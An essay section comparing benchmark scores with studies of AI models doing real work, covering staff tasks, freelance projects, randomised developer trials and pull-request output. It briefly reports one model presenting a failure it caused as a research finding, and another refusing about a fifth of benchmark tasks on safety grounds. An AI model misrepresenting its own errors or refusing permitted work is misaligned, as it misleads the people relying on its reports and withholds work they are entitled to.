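Models should also be assigned to developers at random or by some outside event. If developers save their hardest jobs for the strongest model, it can look worse than a weaker one.

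None of the studies below meets all these conditions, but a few meet the last one quite well.

### Epoch AI's staff tasks

In February 2026 Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, tried to hand over parts of his own job to AI, but it failed every task. He expected that to change by the end of the decade. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how the organisation extended his experiment to other work its staff do regularly.

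The tasks fall into five categories and include designing graphics, analysing data and planning research projects. A model has to find the context it needs and use tools, as an employee would. Epoch grades the result with the rubric it would use for an employee's work, and a score of 100% means it would be fine to automate the task.

In October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led the six models tested, with 65%. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports on a November trial of those two newer models and four others. None of the six met Epoch's standard for an employee, although Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

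The October leaders can be set beside their index scores, which come from Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*:

| Model | Capabilities index | Software part of the index | Staff tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 164 | 65% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | 167 | 65% |

GPT-6 Astra's two-point lead on the index equals about seven weeks of progress at the recent rate. The lead disappears on the staff tasks, but this is weak evidence against the index, since a handful of tasks can't measure such a small difference. The order on the index also depends on the subject, with Fable 5.1 ahead on software. (Epoch's newsletter gave GPT-6 Astra a different score, 169, in November, probably because the estimates shift as Epoch adds results.)

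The staff tasks are much more useful for judging whether a model is good enough, because nobody could tell from an index score of 166 whether a model can do any particular job at Epoch.

Hong and colleagues write that Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of these outputs if an employee had submitted it, so a score of 65% didn't mean that Epoch could use 65% of the work. The models did better on clearly defined tasks than on ones that needed judgment, much as they did in METR's November tests. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment, it set the token budget so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented this as a key finding about the models under test. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced a cluttered chart. A program that checked only for a completed experiment or a valid image file might well have passed both.

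Epoch removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. If that task had counted as a sixth category at 100%, the average would have been about 71%. Removing such tasks makes progress look slower than it is, so anyone following the score from year to year would need to keep them in a separate total.

The removed task is also the best evidence that the trial's results predict real use, because Epoch now partly automates those charts in its daily work. Epoch couldn't have learned from a general benchmark to start with those charts. A demonstration of the chart would have been more useful for predicting performance on that one job than on the design work that Fable 5.1 failed, for which it would have been a poor guide.

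### Freelance projects and research tasks

Realistic tests can disagree with one another as well as with benchmarks. The Remote Labor Index, which CAIS and Scale AI released in 2025, measures what share of 240 freelance projects from 23 fields an agent completes well enough for a client to accept. A reader's comment under Hong and colleagues' article gives early results of 2.5% (six projects) for the best agent and 1.7% (four projects) for GPT-5. About 46% of the failures were below professional standard, and another 36% were incomplete or malformed.

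Models have improved enormously since then, so 2.5% is a starting point for measuring progress, not an estimate of what agents can do now. The old figures are still useful for comparing tests. GPT-5 also did OpenAI's GDPval tasks, where its work was at least as good as the expert's about 39% of the time. Both tests use real professional work and human standards, but a company relying on GDPval would have formed a very different view of GPT-5 from one relying on the Remote Labor Index. GDPval's tasks are mostly self-contained documents, while a freelance client may want a complete product made with specialist software. A realistic test is therefore a good predictor only if its tasks resemble the work someone wants done.

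OpenAI's own research is closer to a real workplace. Udinmwen (2026), writing for the technology site TechRadar, reports company figures from November 2026 showing that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model.

The 46% seems low given METR's finding that the best models have a time horizon of about a working week. A model with a 40-hour horizon should complete about 83% of three-hour tasks, if its success rate falls with task length at the rate implied by METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6.

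Much of the gap could come from a difference in whose time was measured. METR's times are for outsiders to a project, who took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers in one of its experiments. If OpenAI's two to four hours are for researchers who know the code, a three-hour task might take an outsider 15 to 54 hours. For tasks of that length, the same curve predicts success rates from 64% down to 46%. This shows that one can't compare the two sets of results by hours alone, but it doesn't prove that they agree, because METR's experiment was small and the models and tasks differ.

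The spread within OpenAI's figures matters more to a manager than the average. A team that mostly monitors training runs could hand the same model far more work than a team that writes inference code. A demonstration from the first team would badly mislead the second team, and so would a benchmark score that averaged the two kinds of work.

Partial success can still be worth a lot of money. According to Udinmwen, agents cost some researchers' employers up to $23,000 a day, which is more than Carlini's entire C compiler cost. People wouldn't normally spend that much on agents that contributed nothing, but the amount spent is a poor measure of how much the agents contribute.

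### Trials of people working with AI

In these tests an agent works alone, but most people who use agents work alongside them. In the first half of 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. The trial covered 246 tasks, averaging two hours each, on projects the developers knew well. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI.

The jobs took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts had also forecast a speed-up. Neither rising benchmark scores nor people's own impressions of the tools had predicted the slowdown.

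The tools in that trial are long out of date, and the estimate was never very precise. The reanalysis *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* assumes that repeated trials would differ as much as trials in medicine and economics do. On that assumption, the result of another trial could plausibly have been anything from a 55% cut in time to a 193% increase. The finding most likely to last is that people can badly misjudge their own speed, which is also a weakness of demonstrations whose only evidence is a satisfied user.

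METR began a larger experiment in August 2025. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports an estimated average speed-up of about 6% from the new data but describes the estimate as unreliable. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, and it couldn't reliably time people who ran several agents at once.

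Some developers' refusal to take part probably made AI look less useful than it was. Suppose AI saves half of developers 40% of their time and the other half 5%, for an average saving of 22.5%. If everyone in the first group declines to take part, the measured saving will be 5%, however carefully the researchers randomise the remaining developers' tasks.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids the refusals by letting everyone use AI. Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model. They were randomly assigned to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 reached the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

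The design is good because all the participants did the same task and the script's running time is an objective measure. But the 1.8 figure compares one model with another, so it doesn't measure the gain over working without AI. It also comes from a single task, and speeding up code is work that models can practise heavily in training. A company couldn't assume the same gain on work where somebody has to judge the result.

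### Output at work

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their output, measured in merged pull requests. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, or 2.09 times as many. To estimate AI's share of the increase, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, adjusting for changes that affected everyone in the same month. They estimated that AI multiplied output by about 1.5. AI may also have caused some of the company-wide rise, which would put its effect between 1.5 and 2.09. The estimate is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it.

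The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and the number of new features and bug fixes rose at least as fast as the total, so the engineers weren't just splitting the same work into smaller pieces. Working on more days explains at most a fifth of the gain.

The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. The share of changes that developers had to undo didn't rise, so there was no sign of a sudden drop in quality. That figure wouldn't show slower damage, such as code that is hard to maintain.

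He and colleagues also looked for a jump after each of three major model releases. They found no additional gain for AI users over non-users, but the test was weak because only 36 developers worked without AI after the last release.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found a wider gap between activity and finished products. AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%. At the top of that range, coding activity per release more than doubled. A demonstration that ends with a large amount of code, or a benchmark that only checks individual changes, therefore leaves out most of what users care about.

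The most direct test of whether benchmark gains carry over to work came when a US export control directive suspended access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days, starting on 12 June 2026. Most of its users switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which scores about 11 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro. In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) tracked 297 of these developers on the code-sharing site GitHub before, during and after the suspension, and compared them with 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5. Hua also compared developers' work before and after they switched to new Claude models in 2026.

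| Outcome | Change with the newer or higher-scoring model | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Merged within seven days, access to Fable 5 | +1.4 points | −1.4 to +4.3 |
| Merged within one hour, access to Fable 5 | 0.0 points | −5.8 to +5.8 |
| Merged within seven days, five upgrades | −0.9 points | −1.9 to +0.2 |
| Pull requests merged per week, six upgrades | +2.4% | −4.9% to +10.2% |
| Failed an automatic check, five upgrades | +0.3 points | −1.4 to +2.0 |

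The upgrades had brought gains of 5 to 18 points on SWE-Bench Pro. None of them produced a clear rise in merged work.

This is good evidence that a buyer can't assume an 11-point lead means 11% more work, but the paper's title is too strong. Before Fable 5's release, the developers who later used it already merged 93% of their pull requests within a week, so even a perfect model could have raised that rate by only seven points. In a sample that Hua examined, authors merged 95% of the pull requests themselves, which means a merge mainly shows that the author was satisfied. Fable 5 could have saved its users hours, or produced better code, without changing the merge rate.

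Hua checked some outcomes with more room to improve, such as merges within an hour and the number of merges per week. Those didn't clearly change either, although the intervals don't rule out useful gains. When Fable 5 came back, its former users named it in only 27% of their pull requests, down from 82% in the first three days, which would dilute any benefit. For a pull request that used Fable 5, the estimated gain was 2.7 points, with an interval from −2.6 to +8.0.

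The study doesn't show that realistic tasks would have predicted better, because it includes no scores on such tasks. Fable 5 led Opus 4.8 by only 1.6 points on another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.1. Hua attributes this small lead to safety refusals, although it looks like a much better forecast. In about one in five runs, Fable 5 declined the task for safety reasons and Opus 4.8 took over, so the benchmark was partly comparing Opus 4.8 with itself.

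METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic to look for effects on a larger scale. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI.

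If that is right, AI is making a very large contribution to real work. But the study can't show whether benchmarks predict such contributions, because it measures output by progress on benchmarks. Outsiders also can't fully recheck the study, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

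METR (2026) separately tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and judged it substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. METR still thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research.

### Why the measures can all be right

Each of these studies measures a different stage between a model's ability and a finished product. AI can greatly speed up one stage without having much effect on the whole. If a stage takes a share s of the total time and AI makes it g times as fast, then

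overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − s + s/g).

If coding accounts for 36% of the work behind a software release, making it 2.8 times as fast would make the whole process about 1.3 times as fast. This matches the increases of 180% and 30% that Demirer, Musolff and Yang report. Even instant coding would raise the number of releases by only 56%. The 36% was chosen to fit the reported figures, not measured. The calculation also assumes that the other stages stay the same, but people can sometimes avoid a slow stage, for example by building a quick prototype instead of holding a long planning meeting.

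Review is often the next slow stage. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that in many organisations, AI-assisted changes are arriving faster than reviewers can check them. Some teams respond by dropping human review, while others insist that a person remain accountable. Teams that drop human review will merge more code from the same model, so a count of merged code partly measures how willing a company is to skip review.

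Missing context can reduce the benefit of AI before review starts. An agent has to find out or guess why old code was written the way it was, which maintainers already know. At the company that He and colleagues studied, adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022. In older repositories, the estimated increase was 12%, too small to distinguish from no change. The newer repositories also used more modern technology, so age may not be the whole reason for the difference. METR's 2025 trial used mature projects and developers who already knew them well, both of which are unfavourable conditions for AI.

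The choice of tasks probably explains much of the contrast between METR's pilot and Hua's study, although they compared Fable 5 with different models. METR picked a hard task on which eight hours of work left room for improvement. Hua's developers chose their own tasks, and nearly all the changes they made with the older model had already been good enough to merge, so a stronger model had little room to improve on that measure. To benefit from a stronger model, people may have to give it work they wouldn't have given the old one, and Hua found no sign that the developers did this in the first week.

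Learning to use AI well takes time. Output at He and colleagues' company barely changed on the date of the order to double it. Developers gained about 12% when they started using AI, and the increase approached 1.5 times only with much heavier use. The company reached its target in the tenth month. A study covering only the week after a model's release can therefore miss most of the benefit, while one done a year later will mix the model's effect with those of newer models and better tools.

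### Running a trial on one's own work

A company choosing between two models can copy the best features of these studies. It can list the jobs first, then randomly assign one of the models to each. Comparing two models avoids METR's difficulty in finding people willing to work without AI. The company should measure the time until somebody accepts the finished work, including review time, and the reviewers shouldn't know which model helped.

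The number of jobs depends on how large a difference the company needs to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, each model needs about

16 × (σ / δ)² jobs,

where σ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of the job times and δ is the logarithm of the speed-up. If σ is 0.8, detecting a speed-up of 1.8 times takes about 30 jobs per model. Detecting one of 1.2 times takes about 300.

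The company can reduce the number of jobs it needs by asking staff to estimate each job's length before they know which model they will use. Comparing the actual time with the estimate removes some of the variation between long and short jobs. If the estimates cut σ from 0.8 to 0.5, detecting the smaller speed-up takes about 120 jobs per model.
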